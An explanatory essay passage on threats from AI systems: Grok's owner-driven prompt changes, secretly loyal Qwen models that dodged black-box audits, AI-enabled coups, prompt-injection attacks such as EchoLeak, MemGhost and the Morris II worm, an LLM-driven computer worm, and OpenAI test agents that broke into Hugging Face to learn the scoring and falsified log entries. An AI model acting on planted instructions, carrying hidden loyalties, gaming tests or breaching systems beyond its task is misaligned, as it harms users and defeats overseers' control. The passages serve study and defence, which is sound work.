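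xAI's engineers then removed instructions and ran experiments to find the cause, and blamed three lines with 55 words between them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of them mentions Hitler or Jews. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever hateful views were already in a conversation. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt.

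The lines may not be the only cause. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, first suspected the published instructions from the holiday weekend. He also quotes Ian Bicking, who objected that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, xAI's training had left Grok vulnerable to such a change, and the 55 words triggered the behavior.

According to xAI, insiders caused the February and May incidents and a malfunction caused the July one. People outside the company can't check this because xAI did not name anyone involved.

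### Changes that the owner wanted

Other changes to Grok broke no company rule. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's concerns, as New England Public Media (2025) reports.

The New York Times tested the effect of such changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. One asked whether the political left or right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June, Musk accused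 it of "parroting legacy media" on the subject and promised a fix. Under the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. But about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. Because the reporters varied the prompt, their test is good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can shift a model's politics, though not every answer moves the way the writer wants.

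Musk would call these changes corrections, and he announced several of them publicly, so they were only partly hidden. But a person who asks Grok about political violence doesn't learn that its owner disliked the answer it gave last month.

Grok also deferred to Musk without being instructed to. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Palestine. It did not do this when asked for the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Its system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and looked up what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. That line masks a habit the model learned in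 training, and another prompt might leave it out.

There is weaker evidence of changes to Grok beyond its prompt. In April 2025 tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suggests that the company may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in some other way, but ordinary updates could also have had this effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for more openness about controls other than the prompt.

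Anthropic has faced a complaint like those against xAI. In June 2026 Fortune reported that the company had been accused of "secret sabotage" because its model Claude Fable 5 limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers without telling them.

### A loyalty held in the weights

Users can't find a loyalty trained into a model's weights by reading its system prompt. Suppose the chief executive of the firm that supplies the dental clinics' agent also owns a company that sells surgical gloves. The agent could run the servers perfectly but rate that company a little too highly whenever someone asked it to compare suppliers.

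Banerjee and Aarne rank such tampering by sophistication. A general political slant is the least worrying, because ordinary tests detect it. A backdoor with a trigger ranks higher. The most sophisticated form is a model that schemes for whoever it secretly serves, in many kinds of situations and without a trigger. They think current models aren't intelligent enough and don't understand their own situation well enough to do this, but that models may in the near future.

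In May 2026 Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger published *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the first experiment with something between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty. They trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, to favour a particular politician, whom they don't name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even to commit violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

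Models of all three sizes did this in about 70 per cent of matching test conversations. When the user was merely frustrated, the loyalty appeared in at most 2.5 per cent. When the user was just as extreme but supported a different politician, it appeared in at most 1 per cent, and the models otherwise refused to help. The 70 per cent is probably slightly too high, because an AI judge classified the conversations and sometimes labelled them as loyal when a human reader didn't.

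The researchers then audited the models through conversation alone, known as a black-box audit. They used five methods, including asking the model outright whom it served, starting a confession for it to finish, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each method and varied how much the auditor knew. The table gives the best result from any method, as the percentage of answers that revealed the loyalty.

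| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which kind of user sets the loyalty off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which politician the model favours | 10 | 17 | 13 |

The 17 per cent rate is per answer, so an auditor who asked 30 times at that rate would almost certainly get at least one true confession. It would be hard to recognize, though, because models questioned this way often confess to secret aims they don't have. Lamerton and Roger knew the right answer and could discard the false confessions by hand. Only 67 per cent of the answers that their AI judge flagged as confessions were real.

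An automated auditing program, which holds whole conversations with a model, did no better until the researchers told it both the politician and the kind of user. It then brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training, because small models agree to many things when pressed with extreme requests. The larger models gave a clearer comparison.

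An auditor with no inside knowledge could test every pairing of a possible beneficiary with a possible condition. At 20 conversations per pair, 50 politicians and 20 conditions would take 20,000 conversations, which a large developer could run. A thousand of each would take 20 million. The search also fails if the true beneficiary isn't on the list, and an auditor hired by a company might not think to include its chief executive.

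### Screening the training data

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger mixed their planted conversations with harmless ones and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random samples for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the worst rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the worst rating was. The loyalty took hold at both shares, but a developer who looked into any of these planted conversations would have found the attack.

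These are small numbers, and the planted conversations were easy to recognize because they encouraged political violence. Examples that taught a preference for one brand of gloves would look like ordinary shopping advice. Planted examples would also be harder to find if they were rare. If one example in 10,000 were planted, a random sample of 100 would contain one about 1 per cent of the time, so the monitor would have to read everything. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could write examples that seem innocent to any reader, citing research in which models picked up traits from such data.

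They did not test methods that examine a model's internal activity, which may work better. Their models were also far smaller than those in wide use and had no tools to act with. A superintelligent system with a secret loyalty could judge when it was safe to help its master, and behave well during an audit.

Screening the data has an obvious limit when the person planting the loyalty also decides who gets to see the data.

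### Coups without helpers

Anyone who seizes power by force needs helpers who could refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag lawmakers out and did not obey. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it.

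Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, worries that AI could let someone seize power without help from people who might refuse (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group or even one person could do this by using AI systems in those people's place. A head of state could openly replace staff and soldiers with AI that obeys only the head of state. The leader of an AI company could make its AI secretly loyal to them, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials could keep to themselves AI that is far better than people at hacking, planning and weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

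Past refusals support Davidson and colleagues' view that a coup needs many helpers, but plotters have often succeeded with a few units in the capital while the rest of the army waited to see who would win. AI would therefore have to replace fewer people than the size of an army suggests. But a new ruler still needs people to collect taxes, run power stations and keep order for years afterwards, and they can refuse too, so the plotters would need AI to replace more people after the coup than during it.

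AI agents could replace a ruler's officials sooner than soldiers, because they can do much of an official's work at a computer. An army of robots would need factories, spare parts and repair crews, and people run most of these. However, a ruler might not have to replace the people who would refuse orders if AI could identify them in advance by reading every officer's messages. This would require only access to the messages, without robots or superintelligence.

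Plotters who used an AI to stage a coup would have to trust it to obey them. The Grok prompts give little reason for that trust, since they pushed some answers the wrong way. A chatbot's opinions are easy to test and change, but the plotters would get only one attempt at a coup. A reply in the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to give it the means to seize power, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI's real aims differ from theirs, they will have made it very easy for the AI to take power for itself. This objection lowers the chance that the plotters end up in charge, but it does not reduce the danger to everyone else.

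**Would rival companies stop them?** Several companies sell powerful models, so a government under attack could call on another company's AI. This protects people only while no company is far ahead, and one could get far ahead if its AI greatly sped up its own research. Rivals also depend on each other. SpaceX, which now owns Grok, disclosed in a 2026 share filing quoted by Willison that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. That is far longer than a coup takes, but whoever physically controls the machines could ignore the contract. Competition helps less against a head of state, whose government can give orders to every company in its territory.

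A judge can declare an order illegal but needs other people to enforce the ruling. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon four months after he declared martial law, and by then soldiers and lawmakers had already stopped him. If the police and clerks had been AI agents that answered only to the president, the ruling might have changed nothing. Courts are more useful earlier, while a government is still buying these systems and people still staff its offices.

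Users exposed the February line in Grok's prompt without any help from inside xAI, but a secret loyalty gives them much less to find. Creating one may also take few conspirators, since two researchers produced the three loyal Qwen models. At a leading company, conspirators would have to hide the work from many more colleagues, any of whom might leak the plan. That protection weakens as AI systems take over more of the training work and fewer employees see it.

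The argument is most convincing for a head of government who already commands the army and gradually replaces staff with AI in the name of efficiency. Each step might be legal, and there might be no single moment to refuse. The argument is least convincing for a company executive acting alone, who has no troops and faces rivals, employees and a hostile state. It becomes more convincing if the state has put the executive's models into its weapons and offices, because models secretly loyal to the executive would then have the state's power behind them.

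### Why executives are hard to guard against

Company security mostly protects managers from employees and strangers. In May 2025, somebody got around xAI's review process for prompts, and the company responded with stricter reviews. Stricter reviews stop a rogue employee but do little about an owner who can tell the reviewer to approve a change, dismiss the reviewer, or give the job to another team. Banerjee and Aarne's warning that executives can pass off unusual access as a business need applies here too, since altering models is part of the company's normal work.

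Loyal employees may make a model favor an executive without being asked. If Babuschkin's account is right, the employee in the February incident protected Musk from criticism on their own initiative. Outsiders who see only the result can't tell whether an employee guessed what the owner wanted or was told.

Musk's promise to fix an answer by morning also shows how little may prevent an owner from changing what a chatbot tells the public. A newspaper's owner can order a new editorial position but needs journalists to write it, and they may resign or reveal the order. Changing one line in a chatbot's prompt alters every conversation at once.

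### Published instructions and shared control

Published prompts helped in February, when users found the offending line and xAI removed it. But they failed in July, when one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts, as Willison discovered. He called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use. Even then, readers would have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use, and they would learn nothing from it about the model's weights.

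Guarding against a loyalty in a model's weights requires controls on training. A company could require several people to approve each training run and each change to the data, including people whom the chief executive can't dismiss, such as representatives of an outside body. The approvers would need to see all the training data, because screening the data was the method that worked in the Qwen experiment. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole use of them. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. A plotter would then have to corrupt several companies' models, although a head of state might still be able to pressure all the suppliers.

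Outside auditors need to be able to do more than chat with the model. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who could only talk to the model learned nothing until somebody told them the politician's name. Auditors should also confirm that the copy they examine is the one in use, since an executive could show them a clean copy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models, to test whether auditors would notice the tampering. A government or company should not choose its own auditors when its leaders are the possible culprits.

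A model could also refuse unlawful orders, as the soldiers in Moscow and the commanders in Seoul did. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, which could include a rule that their models never help anyone seize power illegally. But the model would have to recognize that an order was unlawful. A plotter could hide this by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks, or by giving the model false reports that terrorists had taken over the parliament. Soldiers can be deceived in the same way, but they can check what they are told by phoning home or looking outside.

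A model that refuses to lock the lawmakers' doors is safer than one that fights whoever it judges to be acting illegally, because refusing leaves the decision with people. A model that fights could take power because of a mistaken judgement. But training can remove refusals selectively. The Qwen models encouraged extremists who supported one politician and still refused to help those who supported others. A president who can order the supplier to retrain the model could have the refusal removed before giving the unlawful order, unless the retraining needs other people's consent.

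## Assistants hijacked by text, and malware that runs on AI

xAI's staff could change Grok by editing its instructions, and Lamerton and Roger trained their loyal models directly. An outsider can do neither, but may still be able to steer an AI assistant by sending it something to read.

A planted instruction is the closest thing to a virus that an AI model can catch. An ordinary virus can infect the computer a model runs on, but the model's weights contain no program for it to attach itself to. A planted instruction doesn't change the weights, and it affects the model only while the model is reading it. But some assistants save what they read and consult it later, and some send text to other assistants, so a planted instruction can last and spread like an infection.

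### Instructions and letters in one stream

Suppose a receptionist at the dental clinics asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's emails. The program that runs the assistant joins several pieces of text together:

1. the clinics' standing instructions, which tell the assistant to be brief and polite
2. the receptionist's request
3. the emails

The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next. One email is from a patient who wants to move his appointment to Thursday. As a joke, he has added a line telling any AI assistant that reads the email to describe him as the clinics' favourite patient. The assistant may then describe him that way in its summary.

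A human receptionist wouldn't mistake the patient's line for an order from the boss, because the boss's orders don't arrive inside patients' letters. The model, however, receives the operator's instructions and the patient's email as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the pieces of text and train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the training only makes the model more likely to treat the email as something to summarize.

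The joke is harmless because this assistant can only write summaries. An assistant that could also open patient records and send emails might follow a malicious instruction in the same way.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, and it can search the emails and files its user is allowed to open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what the researchers did.

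The attacker would send an employee an email that looked like ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot would search the mailbox for useful material and also read the attacker's email. Instructions in that email would make Copilot include confidential details in its answer, in a form that the employee's own software would then send to the attacker. The employee wouldn't have to click on anything and would see, at most, what looked like a broken image.

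Without an account or password, the attacker could have obtained the most sensitive material Copilot had gathered for that employee, including internal files. Microsoft had a filter for such emails and further checks on what Copilot's answers could contain, and the attack got past them all. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the researchers published it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

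Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but the only known attackers were researchers. They assumed that the email would get through the company's spam filter and that the employee would ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email.

Copilot was doing its normal job of finding relevant material and putting it in an answer. A more capable assistant would do that job better, so a thief who hijacked it would get a better selection of documents. Its owner would probably also have given it access to more material.

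### A false memory planted by email

EchoLeak's instructions had no effect once Copilot stopped retrieving the email. In July 2026 researchers described MemGhost, an attack with lasting effects, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026).

The researchers targeted personal agents, which keep notes about their users between conversations. Their main target, the open-source agent OpenClaw, stores these notes in text files and reads the most important ones at the start of every session. The researchers' emails made the agent add a false note to those files without mentioning it in its reply. In a later conversation, the agent treated the note as a fact about the user.

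In one test, the planted note claimed that the user's daily limit on Zelle, a US payment service, had gone up to $10,000. Other tests covered bad medical advice and sabotage of the user's security. Planted notes give an attacker influence over the assistant rather than stolen files. If someone used an email to plant new bank details for a supplier in the notes of the dental clinics' assistant, the clinics might pay the thief months later, and nobody would connect the payment with the email.

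The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the note, did not mention it and later gave an answer that reflected it. Over 56 test cases with the agent working in the background, attacks succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 71.4 per cent of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's tools and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success rates were generally lower when the user could see the agent's replies.

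Crude emails mostly failed. The successful emails came from a model that the researchers had trained by trial and error on their own copy of a personal agent. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so the success rates don't account for spam filters.

Deleting the note is much simpler than retraining a poisoned model, but someone has to know it is there. Few users ever open these files, and an agent that has worked for someone for years might hold thousands of notes. A far more capable agent would be better at spotting a note that contradicts other evidence, but only if it had some reason to check a fact it had apparently recorded itself.

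### Text that copies itself

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that text could spread between email assistants without human help. The researchers named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

Their planted text made a model that read it carry out a harmful task and repeat the text in its own output. If that output went into an email, the next person's assistant would read the text and do the same. In one version, the assistant saved incoming emails in a database and drew on them when drafting replies, so the text could stay there until the assistant retrieved it for a reply. In another version, the text came inside a picture and made the assistant forward the message at once.

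Cohen and colleagues tested this on assistants they had built, running on virtual machines on their own laptops, with their own emails as data. They used three models, including versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and reported the results to OpenAI and Google. A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, about one in five messages written by an infected assistant compromised a new assistant in one configuration.

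That figure allows a rough estimate of when such a worm would spread. Each infected assistant infects, on average:

new infections = 0.2 × messages sent × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant

Suppose an infected assistant sends 30 messages before somebody cleans it up, and each message that reaches the same kind of assistant has a one in five chance of infecting it, as in the laboratory. If half the recipients use that kind of assistant, it infects three others on average, each of those infects three more, and the worm spreads. If only one recipient in 20 uses it, the average falls to 0.3 and the worm dies out. This assumes that each message goes to somebody new and that the laboratory rate would hold elsewhere, which it might not. But it suggests that such a worm would be most dangerous when many people rely on the same assistant.

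MediaPost reported that Cohen and colleagues expected worms of this kind to appear in real products "in the next few years". *AgentWorm* (2026) gets closer to real products by describing text that spreads between copies of the agent OpenClaw, using its actual software. The infections it describes last, whereas Morris II stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email. This was also a research demonstration, and no such worm is known to have spread through a public email system.

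Assistants can also pass text to each other through channels their makers overlooked. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the security company Check Point found that ChatGPT agents working for different customers could leave notes for one another in a shared internal store. In Check Point's demonstration, one agent followed instructions that another customer's agent had left there and handed over its own customer's Gmail data. OpenAI has closed this channel. Agents can also influence one another without an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

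Ben Nassi, who worked on Morris II, and his colleagues have since argued that people should treat these attacks as a form of malware. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reviews cases in which planted text does several things that conventional malware does, such as staying on a system and moving to others. In one case, a calendar invitation was used to make Google's assistant operate devices in the victim's home and secretly watch the victim through the video service Zoom.

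Many copies of one superintelligent system might work in different places and constantly exchange messages. Text that fooled one copy would probably fool the others, and they would have good reason to trust messages from that copy. But their owner could inspect all the messages in one place, which nobody can do for the world's email.

### Why a complete fix may never come

Web programmers once had a similar problem with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a website form, such as in the surname box, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the website's own command and the surname to the database separately, so that it can never treat the surname as a command.

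David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this cure isn't available for language models. A database treats commands differently from data, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He writes that there is therefore a good chance prompt injection "will never be properly mitigated in the same way".

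He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted program that outsiders trick into using its authority for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Developers can lower the risk by training models to rank instructions above anything in the material they read, and Microsoft has found that clearly marking outside text makes attacks harder. David C has less faith in filters that look for known phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, because an attacker can reword the order endlessly. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's filter because it read like a normal request to a colleague.

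His argument shows that nobody can rule out a successful injection, but not that the success rate must stay high. People can be confused too, which is why banks train staff to spot fraudulent emails, but careful people are rarely fooled. A far more capable model might be fooled even less often.

But a low rate may not be low enough, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a defence stops 99 per cent of malicious emails and the attacker sends 100 different ones. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is:

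1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Attackers can also practise in private on a copy of the same assistant, as MemGhost's developers did, and send only the emails that worked. A superintelligent attacker would write better attack emails than any person could, so the defender's model would have to improve just to remain as hard to hijack as it is now.

The problem affects several companies' products. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, took over five AI browsers, which are web browsers with an assistant that reads pages and clicks for the user. According to Notebookcheck, they were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot Edge. The attacks needed only an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post.

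### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

Because the model may be fooled, David C recommends putting the firmest limits in the ordinary software around it. The principle is least privilege: giving a program only the access its current task needs. He quotes a version of the rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

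At the dental clinics, an assistant reading a patient's email could then do only what the patient could do on the clinics' website, such as ask for another appointment. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because an outside sender has no right to read a company's files. But it would also stop the assistant from answering questions that need both a supplier's email and the clinics' own accounts, and answering such questions is much of the reason for having an assistant.

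Another defence is to have a person approve risky actions. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The other extension faked a click from the user, which Claude's extension accepted as real, so the attack didn't use planted text. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, but critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking, because the reading then happened silently.

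Requiring human approval for risky actions has two weaknesses. People get tired of being asked, so they switch the requests off or agree without looking. Someone also has to recognize which actions are risky. In EchoLeak, Copilot's task was to read documents and answer a question, and few companies would require approval for that.

A more thorough approach keeps untrusted text away from the decisions altogether. David C points to a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on such designs. Their system is called CaMeL. For the patient who wants to come on Thursday, it would work roughly like this:

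1. One model sees the receptionist's request and no emails. It writes a plan: find the patient's email, get the date he wants, check the calendar, move the appointment.
2. A second model reads the email and picks out the date. It has no tools, so it can't send or change anything.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of information came from and refuses to use it in ways the clinics have forbidden, such as sending patient records to an outside address.

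The email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never saw the email. The patient could still give a false date, or persuade the second model to report one. The design also can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever the technician's email asks", because the email would then have to determine the plan.

These limits work even if the model is completely fooled, which makes them more useful than better training for protecting a very capable system. However, they also have to withstand the system itself. The software that enforces CaMeL's rules could contain faults that a system far better than people at hacking would find. Owners will also face commercial pressure to loosen these limits, because they will want a superintelligent system to read everything and decide for itself, and each barrier between its reading and its decisions makes it less useful.

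### A worm with a model inside it

An attacker can also put a language model inside malware. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions reported building a worm of this kind in a sealed laboratory network. Their paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), leaves out many details so that nobody can copy the worm.

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of ways to break into computers. WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of machines within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, but it relied on a known flaw in Windows, so patched machines were safe. The Toronto worm instead uses a language model to look for a weakness in each machine it reaches and work out how to exploit it. If that fails, it tries something else, so fixing one flaw doesn't stop it.

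Guan and colleagues used a free model released in 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and didn't train it further. They added software that divided the work into stages, carried notes from one stage to the next and looked up published information about security weaknesses. Small models had done badly in earlier hacking tests, but the researchers argue that those models could already reason well enough and mainly lacked information, which this software supplied.

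The test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and simulations of small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one extra machine and left it alone for seven days. The table gives the averages.

| What the worm had done after seven days | Machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the machine's weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
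| Gained an administrator's control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70 per cent. The paper reports that it exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, and news reports repeated this as nearly three-quarters, but 73.8 per cent is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

Copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. The researchers also included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm read the public notices about these flaws and took over the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Companies often take weeks or months to install a patch, so a worm that can use a newly published flaw within days has plenty of time to attack unpatched machines.

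### Computing power taken from victims

A language model needs a powerful chip, and renting thousands of them is expensive and leaves a trail. The Toronto worm avoids this by installing its model on any captured machine with a suitable chip. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as connected cameras, send their queries to that model, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

The worm's spread and its theft of computing power both worked, but the researchers tested them separately, so no run showed the worm spreading entirely on stolen computing power. They had only 30 graphics chips, so in the 15 runs of the main experiment every copy of the worm got its answers from a shared pool that the researchers provided. In the separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster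 in their runs than it would for an attacker who started with a single suitable machine.

A worm that runs its own model is also beyond the AI companies' control. When attackers use a commercial model, the company can refuse their requests or close their accounts. In one case, Anthropic disclosed a spying operation in which a jailbroken copy of its coding agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six decisions in each campaign. No company can refuse requests or close accounts for a free model running on a hacked machine, which makes emergency measures against a spreading AI much harder.

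### The worm's failures

The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82 per cent of attempts but gained control in only 44 per cent. In two-thirds of the failures to gain control, it had the right idea but wrote faulty code. At other times it reported weaknesses that did not exist, or focused on normal services and missed the real fault.

The model copied itself successfully in 88 per cent of cases, but only because the researchers had written special tools for the job. Without them, it kept making mistakes when installing its own software.

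When one copy of the worm failed to infect a machine, other copies could try again. About ten of the 33 machines were still uninfected after a week, so some targets were much harder than others, and repeated attempts didn't overcome that. If every attempt had had an independent 44 per cent chance, five attempts would have succeeded about 94 per cent of the time. Guan and colleagues say that the worm took about five days to reach half the network because the model had to answer hundreds of questions for each machine.

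Several times, when an attack or a copy failed, the worm rewrote its own code without being told to, in some cases to get around a machine's security controls. The researchers had expected that they couldn't rely on any safeguard inside the machines, so they confined the worm to the laboratory using controls in the software layer underneath, which it couldn't access. They also checked each machine directly, because the worm could have altered its own records.

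### How much harder a real network would be

The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine in the test. No machine ran antivirus software or any other active defence, and each could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues call this unrestricted access between machines a worst case, and say that even a basic division of the network into separate parts would have greatly limited the worm.

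Outside experts made similar points. In *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, whose company tests clients' security by attacking it, says monitoring and login checks in real companies could dramatically change the result. He also thinks defenders have an advantage for now, because the worm has to move very large model files across a network, where somebody could notice the traffic. That advantage will shrink as capable models get smaller.

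In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack, such as writing deceptive emails, before anyone releases a complete worm. He says real networks are "messy", which makes them harder to spread through than a laboratory. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, says in the same article that this mess can also help the worm, because it exploits known flaws, weak passwords and forgotten devices, and large companies have plenty of them.

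The experiment is good evidence that a small, free model can find weaknesses, use them and copy itself for a week without help. It gives little evidence about how far such a worm would get in a defended network, where weak machines are scarce and somebody is watching. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so it left obvious traces, but a criminal would probably try to conceal it.

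The same abilities can help defenders. David Lie, a Toronto professor who wasn't directly involved in the work, said in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) that AI can fix the weaknesses it finds, and called the two uses "mirrors of each other". But Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, told Goldman that most organizations already have more known flaws than they can realistically repair. For example, a hospital can't always restart a scanner to install a patch, even if an AI wrote the patch in a minute.

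### Copies of a far more capable system

People gave the Toronto worm the task of spreading, and the model inside it followed instructions from the surrounding software, so it wasn't a rogue AI. If a criminal released such a worm, that would be misuse. But the experiment is also relevant to the fear that a misaligned system would copy itself to avoid being switched off, because it shows which steps of that plan already work.

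A worm running on a more capable AI would avoid most of the weaknesses observed in this one. This worm's main problem was faulty code, which better models write less often. It took five days to reach half the network because its model was slow, and faster chips would shorten that time. It also left traces that a more capable system could avoid or erase.

A superintelligent system's size, however, could make it harder to spread. The researchers chose a model that fits on a single chip of a kind many companies own. A superintelligent system might need hundreds of chips working together, so it could run a full copy of itself in a data centre but not on a dental clinic's office computers. Moving its weights would also produce far more of the traffic that O'Reilly mentions. It might get round these limits by leaving small models behind as helpers, or by using stolen accounts to run on commercial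 computing services. Guan and colleagues expect that future worms could steal such accounts, and they deliberately prevented theirs from doing so.

The researchers' rule for containing the worm was to keep the controls somewhere the agent couldn't reach. They could be fairly confident about where that was because the model failed at more than half its attacks. If a system were much better at finding weaknesses than the people containing it, they might not learn that it could reach the controls until it had done so.

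## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The Toronto researchers built their worm to spread, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026 did so without being asked and without a hacker steering them. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and they attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Most of the detail comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another, and about 1,300 logs of what the agents wrote and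 did.

That evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the outside report. The logs were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made mistakes and had powered some of the attacking agents. At least 96 logs contain entries that agents falsified in small trials.

### The test and the shared store

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must break in using only that weakness. An agent that succeeds can read a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI uses the results to judge how dangerous a model could be, so it runs the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for attacks.

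Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no open connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them all fetch it from one shared internal store.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

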